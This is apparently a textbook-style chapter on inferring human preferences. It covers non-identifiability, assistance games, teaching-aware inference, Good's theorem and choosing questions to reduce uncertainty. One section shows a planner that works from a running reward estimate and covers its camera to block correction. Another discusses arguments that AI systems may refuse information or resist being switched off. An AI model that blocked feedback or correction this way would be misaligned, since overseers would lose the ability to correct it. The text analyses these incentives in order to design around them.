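So far we have assumed that the system has a correct model of the human. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where the system must learn this model too. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For example, someone who keeps burning onions may like them soft but be bad at judging heat, or may like them burnt and cook them perfectly.

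Some explanations of this sort fit anyone's behaviour. A person might want nothing and act from fixed habits. They might want exactly what they do at each moment, and always get it. Or they might want the opposite of everything they do, and fail every time. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even with full knowledge of what the person would do in every state.

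Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A short program can compute the person's behaviour from any pair that fits, including the true one, and another short program can turn that behaviour into "wants exactly what they do". That absurd explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest one. The true pair is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

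Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner p with reward R explains a person's behaviour, so does a planner that minimizes wherever p maximizes, with reward −R. The second explanation is only slightly longer to describe, because it just negates the planner and the reward. A system that chose the second explanation would work against everything the person wants.

The argument has some weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest program, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" language in which operations like negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for their conjecture that the true pair is complex. The minus-sign argument doesn't need this conjecture, and it seems harder to rebut.

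Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Even a modest assumption, such as that people usually get what they want in easy tasks, would rule out the reversed reward. The argument shows only that values cannot be learned from observation and simplicity alone. Asking people which of their actions were mistakes helps less than one might hope. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

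A practical reply is to start with tasks where the reward is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on such tasks to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal without picking anything up. After the network had trained on 1,280 tasks, a new policy trained on its inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

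This works because the known rewards replace the missing assumption. The method requires a source for those rewards (here, the simulator), and people must behave in the new tasks as they did in the training tasks. When the labelled examples did not cover regions that the policy could explore, the policy could sometimes exploit the inferred reward.

None of this favours interaction over one-shot inference, because a system that keeps a distribution over rewards needs the same likelihoods and can't compute them without assuming something about how people plan.

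### Averaging over rewards

A robot that will learn nothing more about the person's wishes needs only the average reward of each action, as in the kitchen example. Such a robot can also choose longer plans using only the *mean reward*, which averages the reward functions over the posterior, and do as well as if it used the whole distribution.

To see why, fix a policy π and let d(s, a) be how often the system expects to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then the sum of d(s, a) × R_θ(s, a) over all states and actions. If d doesn't depend on θ, the average over θ can move inside the sum:

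E_θ[return of π under R_θ] = Σ d(s, a) × E_θ[R_θ(s, a)] = return of π under E_θ[R_θ]

This holds for every policy, so the best policy for the mean reward is also best on average over the distribution. Ramachandran and Amir prove this for their setting, and Schwarzer and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions. The fair comparison for an assistant that keeps its uncertainty is therefore a system that optimizes the mean reward. Outperforming a system that optimizes the likeliest reward shows less. The mean reward may not match anyone's actual wishes. In the kitchen example, it ranks washing up first, even though that isn't the best action on a soup evening.

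The mean reward is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying one reward function by a positive number doesn't change which action is best under it, but does change how much that hypothesis counts in the average. If the designers divide all the salad numbers by 10, the robot's best action on a known salad evening stays the same. But the average for adding the tomatoes rises from 0 to 7.2, while the average for washing up falls only to 1.64, so the robot now adds the tomatoes and ruins the salad one time in five. Keeping the full distribution doesn't avoid this problem, because the planner still weighs the same numbers.

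The equivalence fails when the system can still learn. If the robot asks which dish the person wants, its next action depends on the answer, which depends on θ. So d also depends on θ, and we can no longer move the average inside the sum. For a robot with only the mean reward, asking is worth at most 1, because asking subtracts 1 from the reward and the best action afterwards is still washing up, worth 2. With the whole distribution, asking was worth 7.4.

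Risk aversion is the other exception, as with the worst-case rule that made Alice's robot avoid lava. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a similar approach, in which the system hedges across several rewards that fit the human data rather than trying to identify the right one. With Brown's methods, the system asks for more human input when it is too uncertain to decide how to act.

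## Assistance games: learning what the human wants while acting

Mistakes in a frozen reward are never corrected. Replacing it with the running estimate from the first section, which new data can revise, corrects many of these mistakes, but it also gives a planner that looks ahead an incentive to prevent the corrections.

### Why a running estimate resists revision

In the kitchen example, the probability of soup is 0.8 just after the person has taken out the pot. This time the robot can't ask, but it will wait a minute before deciding about the tomatoes. In that time the person may get out a lettuce, with probability 0.05 on a soup evening and 0.5 on a salad evening. If the lettuce appears, salad becomes more likely than soup, and the robot washes up instead. The robot could also cover its camera for the minute.

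The planner treats soup as settled, so it expects the lettuce with probability 0.05 and scores everything by the soup column of the earlier table. With the camera uncovered, the plan scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. With the camera covered, the robot is sure to add the tomatoes, which scores 10. The robot therefore covers its camera, and would accept a cost of up to 0.4 to do so. Averaged over both dishes, this is a bad choice. Adding the tomatoes without looking is worth 0, while waiting with the camera uncovered is worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.10 × 40 + 0.14 × 2 = 3.88. (The three probabilities are for soup without lettuce, salad without lettuce, and lettuce.)

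The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Let θ̂ be the current estimate. The best policy for θ̂ scores at least as high under θ̂ as any other policy, including the one the system would follow after revising its estimate. A revision therefore can't raise the score under θ̂ and may lower it. The system might still leave its camera uncovered for other reasons, such as finding the pans, but learning what the person wants never gives it a reason to do so.

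Designers could try to patch this by building a planner that doesn't model its own future revisions. Such a planner has no reason to block them, but it also can't plan to learn anything. Designers could instead add a large penalty for tampering with the source of feedback, but someone would then have to define tampering in advance for every situation, and hand-written rewards already handle that kind of task badly.

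### Putting the unknown reward inside the objective

A better solution is to change what the system maximizes. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π under reward θ. A running estimate chooses the π that maximizes V(π; θ̂), and replaces θ̂ from time to time. The alternative is to maximize

E_θ[V(π; θ)]

where θ is whatever the person actually wants and the average runs over the system's current probabilities. New evidence changes the probabilities, but the objective stays the same. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it in the 2016 paper that introduced the game, the robot has the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward, and learning what that reward is makes it better at this.

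In the kitchen, a robot with this objective scores leaving the camera uncovered at 3.88. With the camera covered, its best action is washing up, which scores 2. It now leaves the camera uncovered and would accept a loss of up to 1.88 to keep it that way. More generally, a planner can always ignore new evidence and act as it would have without it, so evidence can't lower its expected return if gathering it carries no penalty. The robot calculates this return with its own prior and human model, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

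The new objective also fixes a simpler flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers a reward function and adopts it as its own. The robot would then wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that maximizes the person's reward would make the coffee while the person washes.

### The definition of the game

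An assistance game adds a second player to a Markov decision process. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates it with a cooking task in which a human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes).

| Part of the game | Meaning | In the cooking task |
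|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| A_H and A_R | Actions of the human and of the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The prepared units are added |
| Θ | Possible rewards; only the human sees the true θ | Sandwich, soup |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | Reward that both players receive | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
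| P₀ | Prior over the starting state and θ | Each meal equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | Between 0 and 1 |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human learns θ. At every step, they both see the state, choose actions, see each other's choices and receive the same reward. The human's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the robot's can depend only on the history. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected return. In this task, Malik and colleagues assume that the human can't simply name the meal, to imitate how hard it is for people to specify what they want.

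The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the robot learns only when that leads to a better meal. Unlike the employee in the usual employer-employee problem in economics, the robot has no wishes of its own, and its only disadvantage is that it doesn't know θ.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this version is meant to be the simplest case, with one human who knows θ from the start and whose θ never changes. He uses "assistance game" for a wider class of games, and says that the real situation includes many people, changing rewards and a lot of missing information.

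### Planning with a human whose policy is fixed

Suppose that the human's choices depend only on the state and on θ, and not on what the robot has worked out. The game then turns into the hidden-goal POMDP of Fern and colleagues, where each state is a pair (s, θ) and the robot sees only s. When the robot takes action a_R, the probability that the human does a_H and the world moves to s′ is

π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

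and θ stays the same.

A solution is a plan that branches on what the human does. In Malik and colleagues' example for the cooking task, the robot prepares meat first. If the human prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice, and if the human prepares tomatoes, it adds another batch. If the human also prepares meat, the robot does nothing. Each branch responds to evidence about θ and makes progress on the meal.

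### What changes when learning and acting share one plan

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a NeurIPS paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, examines this mixture. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah credited the underlying models to Fern and colleagues and to the 2016 game. His team compared two designs. In *reward learning*, one module works out what the human wants and passes the result to a second module, which acts on it. In *assistance*, a single planner does both.

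Reward learning differs from a full assistance game because it separates learning the reward from acting on it. It can still preserve uncertainty, because the first module can pass on a whole distribution over rewards. Shah's team showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, in which the human communicates first and the robot then acts without learning anything more. In the second phase the robot needs only the mean reward, for the reason given in the previous section. The full game also allows plans that learn first and act later, so an optimal planner for it never does worse than the two-phase design under the same model.

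Shah describes three kinds of behaviour that appear only when the learning and acting phases are merged. The clearest is making plans that depend on future answers. Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her and add the right filling.

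Suppose the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one 3, and an empty crust 0, and that asking subtracts 1. Guessing the filling is worth (9 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5 on average, while making the crust and asking later is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the robot had to finish learning before it started cooking, it could only guess now or do nothing until Alice came home.

People often suggested to Shah's team that a robot could alternate between the modules, perhaps learning for ten steps and then acting for ten. Shah says this doesn't work, and the pie example shows one reason. While the acting module is in control, it doesn't account for any later answer, so it treats an empty crust as worthless. Guessing a filling has an expected value of 5, so the module adds one before Alice gets home.

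The second behaviour is asking only questions whose answers could affect what the robot does. A module whose only task is to learn θ might ask Alice where she would hide if aliens landed, since the answer is part of her reward function. A planner that also predicts the robot's future actions can postpone that question until an alien landing seems likely.

The third is learning from what people do during the task. A robot might start with the dirty dishes, which need washing in any case, and then fetch the mixing bowl when it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie. A reward learner could watch her bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't start helping halfway through the first.

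These comparisons concern how a system behaves after training. Shah points out that developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system, so training a chatbot with RLHF doesn't by itself make it a reward learner in this sense. The paper also compares perfect planners and leaves open how to build one. Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games primarily an analytical tool, and said in 2021 that existing methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems advanced enough to be dangerous.

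### When the human plans around the robot

A person who knows the robot is watching may act differently to be understood. Their best action then depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions. The planner can therefore no longer treat the person's policy as a fixed part of the environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this with an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule with one action for each possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human knows θ and takes the matching action. The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's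 belief about θ, so neither player needs to remember the history. General problems in which two cooperating players have different information are much harder, and provably have no efficient general algorithm.

The drawback is that the coordinator has a huge number of actions. If the human has |A_H| actions, there are |A_H| to the power |Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator can combine each rule with any robot action. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so with six recipes the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 actions to choose from at every step.

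There is also the practical objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, that nobody can program the human. The coordinator's solution gives the best result the pair could achieve if they agreed on a strategy beforehand, but a real person and robot would still need a way to arrive at matching strategies.

### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person demonstrates a task as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a demonstration isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects one.

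In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. An expert demonstrator makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5.

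Suppose that θ is 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

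Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task. A human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then had to continue alone from a random position. The robot inferred the reward using a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward so that its route would resemble, on average, the places that someone with its reward would visit. In the paper's illustrated example, this demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

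Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, and the rewards it inferred were closer to the truth. It did best when it expected a moderately reliable human. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same route. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the instructive one knew how the robot would learn, so the experiment shows that teaching can help, but not that people would teach this way.

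### Teaching and the interpretation that matches it

The robot in that experiment still interpreted each demonstration as an expert's. It can do better if it also considers that the human is teaching. Researchers call the human's teaching *pedagogic* behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it as teaching *pragmatic* interpretation.

Finding such pairs of strategies was too slow for all but tiny games until Malik and colleagues found a shortcut. Planners usually work backwards from the last step, using a calculation called a Bellman update to get the value of each plan from the values one step later. By the time the planner evaluates a robot plan, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate what each action is worth to them:

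Q_H(s, θ, a_H) = the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × (value under θ of the robot's plan from s′ after seeing a_H)

The human then takes the action with the highest Q_H. The planner can work out the best rule for the human directly, so it no longer has to search through every rule the coordinator could give. In the six-recipe example, this reduces the 2,187 combinations to the robot's 3 actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. They measured how long it takes to find an exact solution to the cooking task with two ingredients.

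| Recipes | Coordinator method | Improved update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the coordinator method did not finish within two hours, while the new method took five seconds. Approximate versions handled up to seven ingredients. Larger games need other methods, such as the solver Laidlaw and colleagues built for a Minecraft assistant.

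The same update works for people who make mistakes. The planner can average over the human's actions using any probabilities that depend on Q_H, including those from the Boltzmann model, instead of assuming that the human takes the best action.

In the task with a sandwich and a soup, the robot starts by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn might then prepare bread whichever meal they want, which leaves the robot unsure which one to make. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich, since a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. With three ingredients, human-robot pairs that used these strategies always made the right recipe, while pairs that used ordinary inverse reinforcement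 learning got it wrong up to half the time.

Much of this gain depends on how the human behaves. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired robots with different kinds of human and averaged the results over the robots' assumptions. Simulated humans who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even when they made random errors. Those who didn't teach got it about 70% of the time when they were otherwise rational, and about 40% when they weren't. A small pilot study suggested that real people teach when they work with a robot, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

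Hadfield-Menell found a more extreme version of the problem in his thesis, where a robot helps someone who is still discovering which of several options is best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person uses their actions purely as a code for what they have learned, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions with a different code.

### Settling the goal in a single step

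Even the improved update is too slow for a robot that has to plan while acting. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, identifies a class of games in which the robot can skip the long calculation because one human action reveals the goal.

Its example is the block-building task mentioned in the first section. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will place one more each. The short shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. Suppose the human wants the short shape, the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.25, and the human puts a block at the side.

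An ordinary inverse method assumes that the human acts as if alone. Under that assumption, someone who wants the short shape always starts at the side, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. If the short shape has an initial probability of 0.25 and the human starts at the side, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by adding a block at the side. The human gets the tall shape either way whenever the initial probability of the short shape is below one third, even if the method assumes a more rational human.

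The paper's method adds one round of reasoning. It first models a human who knows how this ordinary robot would respond and that the robot sometimes makes mistakes. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. With a moderate error rate, a human who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side, because only a block on top makes the robot certain of the goal. A human who wants the short shape expects −0.24 from starting on top and 0.80 from starting at the side. The two goals now lead to different first moves, so a robot that expects such a human can treat a block at the side as a sign of the short shape and add its own block there.

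The paper proves that this single round gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two conditions. No two goals can share a best human action, and taking these best actions must lose no reward compared with a game in which the robot already knew the goal. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The proof assumes a human who reliably picks the better action, however small the advantage. When the robot's starting probability for the short shape is below one third and the imagined robot rarely makes mistakes, the advantage becomes tiny, and the human would have to be exponentially more precise to exploit it. The paper tests the method without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task for a range of starting probabilities and levels of rationality. "Corrigible" here means only that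 the human can steer the robot to any of the goals it considers possible.

In response to the worry that this kind of interpretation depends too much on people actually teaching, the paper argues that the method makes the robot more responsive to human actions whether or not the human model is accurate. In the block task, this responsiveness can lead the robot to build the wrong shape. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't trying to teach will start at the side half the time, and the new robot will then build the short shape. If the short shape has a probability of 0.25, the ordinary robot builds the right shape 75% of the time with either kind of human. The new robot is right every time with a human who teaches, but only 62.5% of the time with one who doesn't.

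## Dividing the hypotheses instead of finding the right one

The one-round method in the block task works when every goal leads the person to a different first move, so that one move reveals the goal. An assistant can often act with much less information, because it only needs to know which action is best, and the same action may be best under many different rewards. If the person wants soup, the robot can put the tomatoes in the pot without knowing whether the person likes it smooth or chunky.

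### Answer cells and decision regions

Two ways of dividing Θ matter here. One puts two hypotheses in the same *cell* if the person would say and do the same things under both. The assistant can use evidence to learn which cell contains the true hypothesis, but not to distinguish between hypotheses within that cell. The other groups hypotheses into *decision regions*, each of which is the set of hypotheses for which a particular action is best, or good enough.

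*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses these regions to define when a system can stop gathering information. The system can stop once one region contains every hypothesis that still fits the evidence, even if thousands remain. It has to continue if only two remain but they require different actions.

Skalse and colleagues apply a stricter test to fixed data. It compares the same two divisions but requires every cell to fit inside a decision region, because designers who choose a data source in advance don't know which cell the person will be in. An assistant that already has the person's answers needs only that person's cell to fit.

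If a region includes every hypothesis for which an action is good enough, regions can overlap. Javdani and colleagues give the example of a robot hand pressing a microwave button. Several pushes would work for any one position of the microwave, and each push works for a range of positions. Overlap makes it easier to finish, because any of several regions might contain all the remaining hypotheses. But it also makes it harder to check whether one does. Suppose there are three hypotheses and three actions, and each action works for a different pair of hypotheses. Any two hypotheses then share an action that works, but no action works for all three, so a system that compared hypotheses only in pairs would stop too early.

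### Four dishes and the last tomatoes

Suppose the person wants one of four dishes. The robot can put the last tomatoes in the soup pot, cut them into the salad bowl, or leave them alone.

| Hypothesis | Dish | Probability | Pot | Bowl | Leave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | Smooth tomato soup | 0.4 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| θ₂ | Chunky tomato soup | 0.3 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| θ₃ | Greek salad | 0.2 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
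| θ₄ | Plain tomato salad | 0.1 | −20 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot acts at once, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 for using the pot and −11 for using the bowl, so it uses the pot.

Now suppose the robot can ask one free question beforehand. If it asks whether the person wants smooth soup, the answer is "yes" with probability 0.4, and putting the tomatoes in the pot is then worth 10. After a "no", soup and salad are equally likely, so the pot and the bowl are each worth −5 and the robot leaves the tomatoes alone. The question raises the expected reward to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. If the robot instead asks "soup or salad?", it still won't know which of two dishes the person wants, but it will always know where to put the tomatoes. The expected reward is then 10, the same as if it knew the exact dish.

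How much an answer reveals is usually measured in *bits*. A question whose possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on yields, on average, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over those answers. That is 1 bit for two equally likely answers, and less if one is more likely than the other. The smooth-soup question yields 0.971 bits, while "soup or salad?" yields only 0.881 but is worth far more.

The gap can be wider still. Suppose the person likes bread with smooth soup and with Greek salad, but not with the other two dishes. Asking whether they want bread also yields 0.971 bits. After a "yes", the pot is worth 0, and after a "no" it is worth 2.5. The average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, exactly what the robot would get by acting at once. A system that chose questions only by the number of bits would prefer either the bread question or the smooth-soup question to the one that settles the matter.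 (Shah's team made the same point with the question about where Alice would hide from aliens.)

A system that commits to the likeliest hypothesis would waste some of these answers. After a "no" to smooth soup, it would settle on chunky soup, which has a probability of only 0.5, and use the pot at an expected loss of 5. On average it would get 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so it would gain nothing from the question. But after "soup or salad?" it would do as well as the assistant. On hearing "soup" it would settle on smooth soup, and if the person actually wanted chunky soup, the tomatoes would still go in the right place. A point estimate only has to fall in the right decision region, even if it is incorrect. This is difficult for a one-shot design because its estimate has to fall in the right region for every task the system will ever face, and has to be chosen before any of them has come up.

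### Good's theorem

None of the questions above lowered the expected reward, and this is no accident. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. If e is a possible result of looking or asking, and U(a) is the utility of action a, then

Σ P(e) × max over a of E[U(a) | e] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)]

The left side is the value of learning e and then choosing, summed over all possible results, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Skyrms's short proof in *The Value of Knowledge* rests on the earlier point that a planner can always ignore new evidence. The gain is zero only when a single action is best after every result. With the bread question, for example, the pot is at least as good as anything else after either answer.

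Others had the idea earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, which Skyrms dates to the 1920s, and to a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem assumes that learning is free and doesn't change the available actions or their utilities. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Finally, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out, actions must not change the probabilities of the states. In games where they do, extra information can lower expected utility.

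Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so a real system would at best approximate it. A system that assigns any probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in at least one situation. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes also lead to such refusals. These arguments remove the guarantee, but they show only that exceptions exist, and a system that updates nearly correctly might rarely encounter one in a kitchen. The next section covers how much these exceptions matter for a system that people need to be able to stop.

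### When the answers are noisy

People misspeak, change the subject and mishear the question. Suppose the person answers "soup or salad?" correctly only 90% of the time. The answer "soup" then raises the probability of soup from 0.7 to about 0.95, and "salad" lowers it to about 0.21. The robot follows the answer in both cases, and its expected reward is

0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 + 0.27 × 10 − 0.07 × 20 = 7

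The four terms cover soup reported correctly, salad reported as soup, salad reported correctly, and soup reported as salad. This noisy answer yields 0.456 bits, less than half as much as a perfectly reliable answer about smooth soup, which was worth only 4.

Noisy answers change the probabilities of hypotheses but don't eliminate any. After the person says "soup", all four dishes are still possible, and no decision region contains them all. A robot that waited for one region to contain every possible hypothesis would never stop asking. It should stop when another answer would raise the expected reward by less than the penalty for asking. After "soup", asking again would add nothing, because the robot would use the pot whatever the second answer was. After "salad", asking again would raise the expected reward from about 3.8 to 7 if the errors were independent, so a second question is worth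 asking if the penalty is less than about 3.2.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to evidence that shifts a person's probabilities without making anything certain.

### Choosing questions that separate the regions

When the robot can ask several questions, repeatedly choosing the one with the highest individual value works badly if the questions are useful mainly in combination. Suppose that chunky soup and Greek salad contain onions and the other two dishes don't. Asking only about onions raises the robot's expected reward from 1 to 2, and asking only about bread doesn't raise it. Asking about both identifies the dish and raises the expected reward to 10. If asking each question reduced the reward by 2, a robot that looked only one question ahead would ask neither and miss a net gain of 5.

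Searching every possible sequence of questions is too slow. Even when the regions don't overlap, getting reliably close to the shortest sequence is NP-hard. Javdani and colleagues propose a shortcut called *Hyperedge Cutting*. Their algorithm considers small groups of hypotheses that no single action would suit, and weights each group by the product of its members' probabilities. It then picks the question expected to remove the most weight. When no such group is left, one decision region contains all the remaining hypotheses. The groups have k members, where k is at most one more than the largest number of regions that any hypothesis belongs to. This is large enough to catch cases like the three hypotheses that share actions only in pairs.

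Javdani and colleagues prove that the method needs at most (k × ln(1/p) + 1) times as many questions on average as the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the four dishes that factor is 5.6, a loose guarantee for a problem that one question can solve.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated user had one of 1,682 films in mind, and the system repeatedly asked which of two films was closer to it. The films formed overlapping clusters, and the system only had to find a cluster that was sure to contain the user's film.

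| How the system chose its questions | Average questions: 8 clusters, each film in 2 | Average questions: 12 clusters, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge Cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Separating the clusters as if they didn't overlap | 8 | 6.4 |
| Ruling out as many films as possible | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Best single next question for the decision | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Looking one question ahead did worst, even though it was the only one of the four methods that directly calculated the value of the decision. It did much better in a simulation of the microwave task, where a robot hand touched the object to narrow down 2,000 possible positions before choosing one of 50 pushes. It matched Hyperedge Cutting on this task, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. The methods that tried to identify the position itself, or that ignored the overlap, did worse.

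These tests were limited because the answers contained no errors and the simulated film user judged closeness by the same measure as the system. Computation time also grows quickly with overlap. In the film test, it was 0.026 seconds when each film belonged to one cluster and up to two minutes when each belonged to four.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply a similar idea to comparisons with noisy answers. The standard method chooses the comparison that should provide the most information about the reward's parameters. They argue that this is wasteful, since many different parameters lead to the same behaviour. In their method, the designer supplies a function f that measures how similarly two rewards behave. The system then asks the question Q that maximizes

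E over answers to Q of (E over w and w′ of f(R_w, R_w′))

where w and w′ are two sets of parameters drawn independently from the probabilities that the system would have after the answer. When all the likely rewards behave alike, there is nothing useful left to ask. For the four dishes, let f be 1 if two hypotheses have the same best action and 0 otherwise. Two random draws then agree with probability 0.58 at the start, 0.70 after the smooth-soup question and 1 after "soup or salad?".

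Ellis and colleagues tested the method by having a system learn a reward in one setting and use it in another. In one test, the system asked about spoon positions for a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, then used the reward with a different model of arm. In another, it used a Reddit forum on veterinary questions to learn what makes a good comment, then applied this to a philosophy forum. The new method did better than the standard one in both tests and in a synthetic test, by up to 85%. The answers again came from simulated people, who gave the answer that matched their true reward about 95% of the time.

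The designer still has to choose f, which requires knowing roughly how the system will use the reward. In the tests, f relied on examples from the second setting. A designer who doesn't know which tasks the system will face can't tell which differences between rewards are safe to ignore.

### What a later task changes

Suppose the robot must also finish the soup after dealing with the tomatoes. Blending is worth 10 if the person wants smooth soup and −10 if they want chunky soup, while leaving the lumps is worth the reverse. On a salad evening, neither action matters. The smooth-soup and chunky-soup hypotheses were in the same decision region before, but the new task separates them.

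| What the robot learns at the start | Bits | Value for the tomatoes | Value for both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bread or no bread | 0.971 | 1 | 8 |
| Smooth soup or not | 0.971 | 4 | 11 |
| Soup or salad | 0.881 | 10 | 11 |
| Smooth soup, chunky soup or salad | 1.571 | 10 | 17 |
| The exact dish | 1.846 | 10 | 17 |

Information that was useless for the tomatoes can become valuable when there is another decision to make. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this effect in general. When the rewards of two separate decisions add up, the gains from any piece of information also add up, and by Good's theorem neither gain is negative. Adding the second decision can therefore only raise the value of a question or leave it unchanged.

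The extra 6 is the value a correct point estimate would have added over an answer that only separates soup from salad. A one-shot design has to obtain that estimate in advance. An assistant can ask "soup or salad?" now and "smooth or chunky?" when it is time to blend, and it needs the second question on only 70% of evenings. But if the person will be out by then, it should ask both now. The assistant can work this out by planning for the later task, but it will stop asking questions too soon if it considers only the tomatoes.

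If any task might come up, the decision regions shrink until hardly any ambiguity about the reward is harmless. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same background reward to many tasks. For a driver, this might include courtesy to pedestrians and other cars. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parallel parking. Amin and colleagues prove that two background rewards, each giving a number to every state, lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The constant never affects behaviour, so learning the rest of the reward is enough for any future task.

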